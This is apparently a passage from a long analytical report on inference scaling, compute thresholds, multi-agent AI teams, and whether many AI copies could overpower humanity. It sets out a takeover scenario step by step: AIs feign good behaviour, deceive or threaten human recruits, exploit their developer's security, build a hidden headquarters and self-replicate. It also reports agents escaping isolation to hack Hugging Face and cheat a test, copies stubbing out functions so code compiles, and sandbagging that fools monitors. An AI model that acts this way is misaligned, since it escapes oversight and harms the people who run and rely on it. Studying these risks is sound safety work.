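A tester can measure performance at several budgets, fit a curve and estimate how the model would perform at larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, along with the scaffold, the number of answers allowed and any feedback the model received. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", large enough that extra tokens no longer let the model complete additional tasks.

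Forecasts of this kind can easily go wrong. If a model never succeeds at any feasible budget, there is no curve to fit. Scoring partial progress helps. On AISI's 32-step network attack, for example, testers could see models getting further long before any of them finished. Forecasting is also hard when a model solves almost everything. Testers can no longer learn much from AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks about what a larger budget would add for the best models.

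Many short attempts are also a poor substitute for one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. The advantage of splitting the budget tended to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who used short attempts to predict what these models could do with a large budget would have underestimated them.

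Testing with a larger budget than ordinary users will choose is more direct, and for now it's often affordable. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 at $10 per attempt. With 100 times the tokens, the same tests would cost $355,000, and testing each additional scaffold would cost another $355,000. Fixed spending limits may soon be too low. ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, but every Astra run it published cost more than $17,000.

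Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which includes the cost of failed attempts. This cost is very high at small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A tester with limited money can sensibly stop at the lowest point. But an attacker who badly needs one success may be willing to spend far more, so the model's performance at that point is not a safe estimate of the most it could do.

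A developer also needs to repeat important tests after release, because scaffolds and prices keep changing. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond to a bad result by restricting access or limiting the tokens per task, but it can't do either once the parameters are public.

Developers' published tests don't always make such comparisons possible. AISI wrote in March 2026 that some organisations disclosed their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, but that the practice was not yet consistent. In its later post, it wrote that leading providers, which it did not name, were now supporting better evaluation and reporting. McFadyen and colleagues cite Meta's 2026 safety report on the Muse Spark model as evidence that extra inference improves performance on cyber tasks.

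### Laws that count training compute

Some laws use training computation to determine which models need oversight. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which face extra requirements. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses 10²⁶ FLOP together with a revenue test. A US executive order under President Biden also used 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government has since withdrawn it. None of these thresholds counts the computation used to run a model after release.

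Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much inference. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP is well below both thresholds, while 10²⁷ is above both. His rule of thumb gives a slightly lower figure of about 6 × 10²⁶, and the estimates behind the rule range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸.

Matching a model at the EU threshold would take much less inference. By the same rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 27 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁵. That is a little more than the twentyfold difference between AISI's two cyber budgets. In MIRI's comparison on science questions, 14 times as many tokens made up for the same difference in training compute.

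Ord's example is at the far end of what is plausible. He notes that many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of extra computation can overcome, and that getting past it takes substantial research and engineering. But someone who needs help with a single important task could try a very large increase in computation for that task alone.

Ord became somewhat less pessimistic during 2025 about governing AI through compute thresholds. In his February essay for Forethought, he wrote of "breaking" that strategy, but in the October version he said only that inference scaling complicates it. He added that models with a lot of training also benefit from longer thinking, so the most capable systems are still likely to be above the thresholds, even if some models below them become dangerous.

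That supports Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's defence of thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The filter only has to pick out a small number of models, which regulators can then test to decide what safeguards they need. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before the model exists and can be tested.

The filter probably catches most of the models that matter to the many-copies argument. A company with enough hardware to run millions of copies is likely to have trained its best model with far more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already above 10²⁵ in 2024. The filter is less likely to catch a smaller, openly available model that somebody uses with an enormous budget for a few harmful tasks.

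Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be awkward, because the same model would fall above or below the threshold depending on who used it and for what. The present rules are meant to identify dangerous models rather than dangerous uses. Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning. This would cover more of these models, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify.

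Regulators could also rely more on tests of what models can do with large inference budgets. Ord thinks this is possible under the EU AI Act, because Article 51 lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. He says SB 53 does not allow it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. A rule based on capability would still need to set a budget for the tests, so regulators would face the same question as AISI about how much inference compute is enough.

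Neither kind of threshold helps much if the law applies only once a model goes on sale. Inference used to produce training data counts toward the EU's limit, but Ord notes that the Act requires oversight only when the developer places the model on the EU market. A company could keep its best model for internal use, give it very large inference budgets and greatly increase what it can do without outsiders knowing. He suggests this strengthens the case for regulating the companies themselves and requiring them to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

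## Do many copies achieve more than a few?

A million copies of an AI are roughly a million times as useful as one if they have a million unrelated jobs, such as answering customers' questions. But a research programme or an attempt to seize power is closer to one large job. The copies have to divide the work, tell each other what they find and avoid all making the same mistake.

### Work that has to happen in order

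Some parts of a job can't start until others have finished. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that these parts limit how much a machine gains from extra processors, and the same limit applies to workers. If a share *s* of the job has to happen in sequence and *n* workers divide the rest perfectly, they finish the job faster than one worker by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{n}}$$

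If *s*, the sequential share of the job, is 10%, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred are 9.2 times as fast, and a million are just under ten times as fast. Adding workers can't make the job a full ten times as fast, because the sequential tenth still takes as long as before.

A faster copy speeds up both the sequential and parallel parts of a job. By Erdil's figures for a 70-billion-parameter model, the chips that run 1,500 copies at normal speed could instead run 100 copies about six times as fast. On a job that is 10% sequential, the 1,500 copies finish 9.9 times as fast as a single normal copy. The 100 fast copies finish 55 times as fast, although together they generate less than half as many tokens per second as the larger group. The larger group finishes sooner only if less than about 0.1% of the job is sequential.

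Making the copies faster shortens the sequential work they do themselves, but not the time they spend waiting for a laboratory test, a factory or a person's reply. If a tenth of a job is sequential and half of that tenth is waiting, the job can go at most 20 times as fast, however quickly the copies think.

Amdahl's formula also assumes that the job stays the same size. With more copies, an owner could take on a bigger job, for example by trying a thousand designs in the time it used to take to try ten. The benefit of the extra copies then depends on how much better the best of a thousand designs is than the best of ten.

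### What identical copies can share

Fred Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later. Newcomers take up their colleagues' time while they learn the work. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows much faster than the group, from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred.

AI copies mostly avoid the problem of bringing newcomers up to speed. A new copy only has to read the project's documents, or it can start as a duplicate of a copy that is halfway through a task, with the same context. But a hundred copies have as many pairs that may need to coordinate as a hundred people do.

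In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom argues that copies should also collaborate better than people because their weights are identical. An improvement to one copy's weights works in all the others, while people have to pass on a skill slowly, through teaching and practice. Any copy can also understand what another writes.

A commenter under the post doubted that copies could pool what they learned separately. Fine-tuning, which is brief extra training for a particular task, tends to make a model slightly worse at other tasks. If a million copies each learned a different task this way, nobody could merge them into one model of the same size that did all million tasks equally well.

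Another commenter replied that developers already combine updates from thousands of chips in every large training run, with each chip working on different data. He imagined millions of copies doing ordinary work and sending only their new or difficult examples to a central group of a few thousand chips, which would keep training the model and send out small updates. Almost no copy would be more than a few hours out of date. devrandom expected that one shared update an hour might be enough, because most of a copy's findings fit in a few words. For example, a copy that searches its part of a problem without success only has to report that it found nothing.

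Copies that share every update can't specialise, though. The sceptical commenter expected a model trained only on DNA sequences to predict DNA better than a model of the same size trained on DNA and computer code. An owner who wanted specialists would have several families of copies, and copies could share updates only within their own family. He also questioned whether identical minds always understand each other, since he sometimes couldn't follow code he had written the night before.

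In the experiments described below, the agents exchange text while they work and their weights stay fixed. The experiments therefore don't test the advantage that devrandom and his supporters consider most important.

### One mistake, a thousand times

Copies with identical weights also share the same blind spots. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues discuss this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper on using AI agents for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. They argue that shared weights, data and training may make the agents' outputs more correlated than those of human researchers. They also warn that people could combine even correct results into an overconfident conclusion. For example, a manager might treat agreement among five copies as five separate confirmations. The paper gives reasons to expect correlated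 errors but does not measure them.

A standard formula from statistics gives an idea of how much correlation could matter. Suppose *N* copies each estimate the same quantity, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is *ρ*. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

independent estimates. This is Amdahl's formula with the correlation in place of the sequential share. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth 9.9 independent ones, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. At 0.5, the limit is two.

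*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many of a real team's agents contribute independent evidence. The name comes from an old finding that people pull less hard on a rope when they pull as a group. The estimate is based on how much the agents' answers differ and how often they are right and wrong on the same questions. One of the method's two fitted numbers, β, indicates whether extra agents will keep adding evidence. If β is close to zero, the team has reached a ceiling. The team's owner could use the same measurement to test remedies, such as building the team from different models.

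If copies tend to give the same wrong answers, that would also explain why extra attempts improved majority voting so little in Brown and colleagues' tests. Shared errors do less harm where software can check the work, because only one copy needs to find the right answer. But if every copy misses the same thing, they all still fail.

### Teams against single agents

A fair test of teamwork gives a single agent as much computation as the whole team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of this kind. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and instructions. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team of up to four agents. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In the others, a manager agent assigned the work, the agents debated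 as equals, or the team had both a manager and some direct discussion. The single agent got extra rounds of reasoning to match the teams' computation.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | About 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | About 21% |
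| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | About 56% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all benchmarks and kinds of team, but the results varied very widely. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. In one example, one agent read the news about a merger, another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations, while a manager combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and made little progress on any of them.

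Making an object in PlanCraft takes a few steps, each depending on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to making the object, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up tokens that the team needed for planning.

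Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since their statistical model explains less than half of the variation in results. The figures for the two software benchmarks come from just 20 tasks each. When agents worked separately, nothing compared their answers or picked the best one, so their poor results are not evidence against repeated attempts.

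The comparison may even have favoured the teams, because Kim and colleagues matched the number of reasoning rounds rather than the number of tokens. They estimate that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) instead gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, on questions that require combining facts from several places. Across three model families, a single agent did at least as well as five kinds of team, except when it could no longer make good use of its context. *PACE* (2026) breaks these results down by budget. With 100 thinking tokens, a team that debated its answer was 7.7 points ahead of the single agent, but that budget was too small for either to finish reasoning. The team was 1.2 points behind with 500 tokens and 2.3 to 3.5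 points behind with 1,000 to 10,000. The single agent did at least as well whether or not it found the questions easy, so the 45% threshold does not apply everywhere.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) compared a single agent with a team that had separate roles for planning and carrying out the work. Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only tied the single agent at 0.739.

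Larger teams also have to communicate more. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as teams grew, while token use rose with the square of the number of agents, much as Brooks's count of pairs would suggest. Performance fell most on logic problems, where the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model dropped by 27% between one agent and eight. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

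If token use kept growing with the square of the team's size, a team of a million would use a trillion times as many tokens as one agent, or a million times as many per member. A population that large would have to split into groups that rarely communicate with each other.

### Ten teams of ten

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a hundred agents split up in this way. The 12 tasks were long and included writing fast programs for AI chips, formal mathematics and structural design. Each agent had 12 hours, and software scored every submission. All the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Team members shared an online forum and had no manager.

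Ten teams of ten agents beat a hundred separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, counting only the best result from each side. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of 100, the ten smaller teams beat it by 8% to 30%. The team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks, and on two of them it did worse than the best of a hundred agents that never communicated.

The explanation combines two effects. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* independent tries is on average

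$$\mu + a_N\sigma$$

where *a* is 0 for one try, about 1.5 for ten and about 2.5 for a hundred. A hundred separate agents get the most from luck, but each one is weak. A single big team has only one try, so it gets nothing from luck. On a task that involved classifying the points of a network, one agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, and one team of ten scored 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula therefore gives about 82 for the best of a hundred agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. The measured advantage was somewhat larger. Over all 12 tasks, the formula picked the right winner nine times.

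For a million independent tries, *a* is about 4.9, so going from a hundred copies to a million would not quite double the gain over an average copy, while using 10,000 times the hardware. The formula fits poorly where scores are far from a bell curve, and the extra copies could be worth more than this estimate if they produced a rare, very valuable success.

On the same network task, adding a second agent helped more than letting one work longer. A single agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, while two agents working together for six hours scored more than five points higher. An agent running at twice the speed would do twelve hours of work in six, so doubling the speed would have added very little. Amdahl's argument for fast copies applies when an agent can keep making progress alone, but this one had mostly stopped improving after six hours.

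For the price of five agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the teams of small models also got better results on four of eight tasks and worse on the other four. Sol's scores varied little from one run to the next, so buying more runs didn't help much. But without software to score the results, someone would have had to find the best of the small models' many attempts.

Most of these agents had no special training in teamwork. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a single 120-billion-parameter model learned to play every role in a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists who all received the same reward. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% as a company of nine. The company outscored the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 points higher across all 16, though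 it gained nothing in coding. When two other models used the same set-up without this training, their scores fell on 12 of the 16.

Most of the gain came from using more tokens, since a single agent allowed to write as many tokens as the whole company achieved about four-fifths of the gain. The company's main advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculate that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent took. Making eight separate attempts and selecting among them also scored about as well, but took nearly twice as long as the company.

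Companies have already run far larger groups. Zarov and colleagues cite the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once to produce its claimed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is evidence that a group of that size can produce something, but without a comparison against a hundred agents, it doesn't show that so many were needed.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

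Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that copies of Claude finished the translation in 11 days while he supervised. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product. However, the developer Willison (2026) examined his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found evidence that it ran on the Rust version of Bun.

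Sumner used about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days. At most four ran at once, each with 16 copies, so the peak was about 64. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, and the whole job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens for a day of human thought, a working year for three engineers is equivalent to about 180 million tokens. The copies used nearly four times that many, close to the low end of the range that Epoch calculated from METR's tasks.

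If all 64 copies ran the whole time, each wrote only about 11 tokens a second, slightly more than the human rate of 8.3. Leading models can write far faster, so the copies must often have been idle or waiting. Sumner mentions that one slow file search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes. The port was quick much more because many copies worked day and night than because each one wrote quickly.

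The work of translating the files was easy to divide among the copies. After Sumner had spent three hours working out the rules with Claude and tried them on three files, the copies committed nearly 800,000 lines on 4 May alone, though none of it worked yet. Most of the remaining time went on compiler errors, failing tests and clean-up. The copies could divide some of this too, including about 16,000 compiler errors, but the program had to compile before they could run it, and run before they could test it.

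The copies interfered with each other's work. Two minutes into the main run, one set aside unfinished changes, another brought them back and a third deleted uncommitted work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the copies among four separate working folders. Later, some copies got code to compile by replacing the difficult functions with empty ones, and he had to change the instructions again. The copies already knew Rust, but one person still had to design how they worked together and fix it when it failed.

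At least two other copies reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Sumner gives examples of serious memory errors they caught, so a copy with a fresh context can be a useful critic of its own model's work. But 19 known errors got through, mostly in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, although human reviewers might have missed the same errors.

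The port was also unusually well suited to many copies, because few large projects come with a complete specification and an automatic way to tell when they are finished. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do. Its test suite did not depend on the programming language and made more than a million checks on each operating system.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

A person designed the organisation that the Bun copies worked in, but in July 2026 a much larger group of agents organised itself. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when its agents got out of their isolated environments and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700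 of them joined the attack.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises METR and Redwood Research's findings on a group of agents. More than 50 agents had posted within a few hours of the first message. They ran joint projects over several days, and one agent directed a large share of the group's work on cheating in the test. Some agents volunteered to end their attempts early so the others could learn from the result.

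This is better evidence for Karnofsky's assumption about coordination than his own remark that AIs could email each other. Hundreds of copies found a way to communicate, divided up work and made sacrifices for the group, although nobody had assigned them to a team. But they may have had practice. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

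It is hard to tell whether 700 agents achieved more than a few would have, because nobody ran the same test with 20. A single agent found the opening that led to the attack, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. Having so many agents certainly helped to spread the discovery, and may also have made it more likely that one of them would find an opening at all.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the test's automatic scorer would reject answers they had clearly got by cheating. The most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the scorer worked, so this belief led a large part of the group to seek information it didn't need. Identical weights may have contributed to the shared belief, but the agents had also drawn this conclusion from the same published paper and could reinforce it in their messages.

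The agents could cooperate unusually easily because they had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were running with reduced safeguards, and a single internal research model was mainly responsible. Even so, about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack. Copies with different tasks, or with something to lose by helping each other, might not cooperate as readily.

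OpenAI requested the investigation and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach. They could therefore describe in some detail how the agents worked together, but not how much damage the group did or how that compares with what one capable agent could have done.

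## Would the copies be enough to overpower humanity?

Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes that several hundred million copies would equal roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He adds that they would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to one, and the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one. People of working age would still outnumber the copies by at least ten to one, so the argument depends on whether the copies could become more numerous and better armed.

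### How a large population could win

Karnofsky expects AIs to become numerous mainly because people will run more of them for profit. In his scenario, the company that builds the first human-level system has its copies trade, invent products and research ways to run AI with less computation. The company buys more hardware with the profits, and the research lets each chip run more copies, so the population grows faster as it gets larger. Other companies then use AIs to make decisions, drive vehicles and operate robots, and armies use them to fly drones. He thinks this "virtual economy" could become at least as big as the human one.

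He assumes the AIs want to take over, but expects them to behave well for most of this period because good behaviour leads people to use more of them. Their main weakness is that people could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers. They therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", somewhere they can run servers and factories without interference.

The AIs could recruit people by deceiving or threatening them, or by sincerely promising to treat them well after a takeover. These allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the AIs' headquarters would be hard to tell from an ordinary business. The AIs could also exploit security holes in the systems of the company that runs them, and make it look as though they still worked for it. If they already operated military equipment, they might be able to defend some territory or make a deal with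 a government.

AIs with a secure headquarters could earn money, build factories and develop weapons there. Governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries, especially if the AIs' full plans remained unclear. Once the headquarters was strong enough, AIs elsewhere would join it. People could shut down the AIs they caught, but would then struggle to get any use out of their own servers and robots. Karnofsky thinks the AIs could win by acquiring a huge quantity of military equipment or a few extremely powerful weapons, or by taking control of most other people's computers.

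He offers several routes through most of these steps, so blocking one route may not be enough. But the AIs must complete every step. If there were five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the plan would succeed about a third of the time. At 95% per step, it would succeed about three-quarters of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, and the AIs could repeat a failed step if nobody noticed the failure.

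### When few copies exist

Cold Takes also considers what would happen if people deliberately gave human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computing. Shulman describes this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, find some human allies and start earning money to rent more servers. It might look like a group of people renting servers for quantitative finance. Karnofsky thinks this situation is in many ways more dangerous than the first, because an escaped AI would have little competition for server space.

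The starting number matters less than the speed of growth. If one copy escaped and the number of copies doubled every month, there would be 300 million after about 28 months. Starting with 1,000 copies would shorten that by only ten months.

The argument assumes there is always more hardware to take over. Anthropic said in 2026 that it could not meet its customers' demand for computing, which suggests few good chips are idle. An escaped AI would have to outbid paying customers or take chips from them, and either could attract attention.

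### Bodies, power stations and chip factories

An AI without a body can't repair a cooling system or build a chip factory. Karnofsky argues that AIs could get around this by recruiting people and operating robots and military equipment remotely. Recruitment works best while people either don't know they are working for an AI or expect to benefit from it. In an open conflict, many recruits would presumably stop helping, and other people would try to cut off the AIs' electricity.

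This dependence protects people more against extinction than against a loss of control. AIs that killed everyone would need to run the mines, power stations and chip factories themselves, or do without new hardware once the old chips wore out. But Karnofsky's definition of defeat also includes enslaving people or forcibly containing them, and AIs that kept people alive and under their control could make them do the physical work.

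Physical work also takes time. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that examines Karnofsky's argument step by step, points out that a new design is worth little until someone can make and sell it. That involves building successive versions, finding components, running trials and getting official approval. Drugs have taken around 10 to 15 years to get from invention to market, and energy technologies often several decades, although a phone app may take only weeks. More copies would speed up the thinking, but they would still have to wait for many of the other stages.

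This slows the AIs' earnings and would also slow the building of robots and weapons. However, AIs preparing a takeover would not wait for a regulator's approval, and they could try to seize existing weapons instead of making new ones. The delay would therefore give people extra time in some versions of the scenario but very little in others.

### Would rival AIs protect people?

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, the loyal systems might stop the disloyal ones. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about technology. But he thinks it fails if the AIs share goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate, because the outcome then depends on how the AIs' total numbers and resources compare with humanity's.

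The objection is much stronger if only one developer's AI turns against people. According to Epoch AI's figures, no leading developer had much more than a tenth of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If a model took over all of its own developer's chips, rival developers could use much of the remaining computing to find its copies, repair security holes and work out its plans.

The AIs may be more alike than this. The 2036 post cites Evan Hubinger, a researcher who argues that later developers will probably copy the first design that works, so the first generation of very capable systems is likely to be either all safe or all unsafe. If so, having more developers adds little protection. But the post adds that separately trained models might have different aims even if their designs were similar, and that copies that kept learning after release would become less alike.

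Competition could also make the rival systems less safe. A government that saw another country reach human-level AI first would be under pressure to catch up quickly and would have less time to check its own systems.

The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 is the best evidence that copies can cooperate without permission. But the agents all belonged to OpenAI, and a single research model was mainly responsible, so the attack is much weaker evidence that an OpenAI model would side with a Google or Anthropic model against people.

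### Warning signs and the developer's own servers

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to win together, and then suddenly start fighting. He predicts scattered incidents of AIs causing trouble, but none serious enough to make the world stop using AI.

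The Hugging Face attack fits that prediction fairly well, since Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering a month later. But it counts against Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs would be patient. Hundreds of agents exposed themselves by attacking a real company, mostly to find out how a test scored them. If AIs generally behave like this, people will get many warnings while the systems are still weak. Incidents are a biased sample, though, because an AI that was waiting for a better opportunity would not cause one.

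Tests have a similar weakness. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, some models can deliberately do badly on a test when told to, subtly enough to fool automated monitoring. When the report came out, AISI had not detected any model doing this without being told to. Its methods for catching models that underperform on purpose were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

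The copies would start on their developer's hardware, where the developer can watch them and switch them off. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and received private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

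METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. Karnofsky's argument requires a secure base, and copies that security staff can find and delete don't have one. In early 2026 the agents were therefore far from meeting this requirement, though METR expected the gap to narrow substantially within months.

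The assessment was voluntary. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing, as long as it did so before approving the release of its private information. The companies could also remove private details from the published report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to those conclusions.

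### Are hundreds of millions of copies necessary?

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* accepts that a takeover is plausible but doubts that it would need so many copies. The post describes its main conclusion as weakly held and its view as a non-specialist's. It first questions how anyone would use so many new workers. If the manager of a trading firm suddenly received a million staff, they would have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy before most of the staff could do anything useful.

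Some kinds of work would be easier to coordinate across many copies. A million drones watching a city might be easier to manage than 1,000 office workers whose tasks have to happen in the right order, and scientific research may also divide up well. More capable AIs could supervise the others, and organisations would have had years of practice with weaker systems. But the developer would probably have only six months to two years before competitors had similar AI, which is not long to find good uses for several hundred million AI workers.

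The post also predicts that governments will be heavily involved, partly because training would be so expensive. At 2021 prices, Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP of training would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. The post notes that the price of computation was halving every two and a half to four years. At those rates, the same training would still cost roughly $160 billion to $740 billion in 2036. A government that paid for it might care more about drones, mines and surveillance than about the commercial research Karnofsky describes.

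Such a government would also want to protect its AI from spies and missiles. It might build a fortified site with its own power supply and a small, isolated staff. People would then be building the AIs a headquarters, which in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs have to get by tricking, threatening or persuading people. The post suggests that it could be hard to tell when a site that protects AI from foreign enemies had become one where AI was avoiding human control.

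A few thousand copies inside such a site might be more dangerous than millions that answer customers' questions, so a low copy count alone is not reassuring. But this version of the scenario depends on a forecast of intense conflict between the United States and China, and according to the post, the situation would be too chaotic to predict with any confidence.

To refute Karnofsky's conclusion, a critic would have to show that the AIs could not complete some step by any available route. Doubts about management or money are not enough, because the AIs could do without some of the growth he describes. Getting secure hardware is probably the best candidate for such a step, because powerful AI needs large numbers of chips, most of them in buildings that companies and governments know about. If people could reliably find and switch off every large group of chips running hostile AI, the AIs would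 lose however clever their plans were. To prevent this, they would have to hide, defend their sites or persuade the people in charge not to act.

### Copying themselves onto other machines

An AI that could run itself on outside hardware would be much harder to switch off. In 2024, METR analysed how a population of AIs might support itself outside anyone's control, and found no decisive barrier to that population growing large. AISI has tested the individual skills this would require, such as getting access to computing power and money, copying a model to a new machine and keeping it running there.

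The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of AISI's tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. The tests were also simpler than the real tasks. If a model had a 60% chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The best models did worse than average at the later stages, so their chance of completing all four was probably lower.

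These figures measure ability. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AISI had no evidence at the time of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes a later test of the whole process by Palisade Research, an AI-safety group. Some models copied themselves to another computer after the researchers told them to. The researchers had deliberately left weaknesses in the test network, and Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part, said it was much less secure than a real company's. He also thought that defenders would notice 100 gigabytes moving across a company's network each time another machine was hacked.

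*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes tests on Anthropic's simulated network of eight machines. One fairly large open model spread to all the other machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could complete only some of the steps, but Anthropic estimated that a small model might be able to complete them all by the end of 2026. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs a software company, objected that the researchers had told the model to spread and had left the target machines without passwords.

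The most capable models matter most to Karnofsky's argument, but they are not the ones that spread most easily. Nolan writes that some of them may have more than 5 trillion parameters and have to run in data centers, where developers can monitor them and shut them down. At half a byte per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model takes up 2.5 terabytes, 25 times the size of the transfer that O'Reilly thought defenders would notice. A small model can hide in many more places, but even a million copies of it might all lack expert-level ability.

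Longer thinking could make a small model more capable, but it needs a lot of computation, and cheap devices provide very little. In Anthropic's tests, a small model running across several cheap devices was slow. If it wrote a hundred times as many tokens, it would take a hundred times as long. Inference-time scaling therefore helps a few copies on stolen or rented data-center chips more than it helps a large population of copies on household electronics.

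### A thousand chips for one expert

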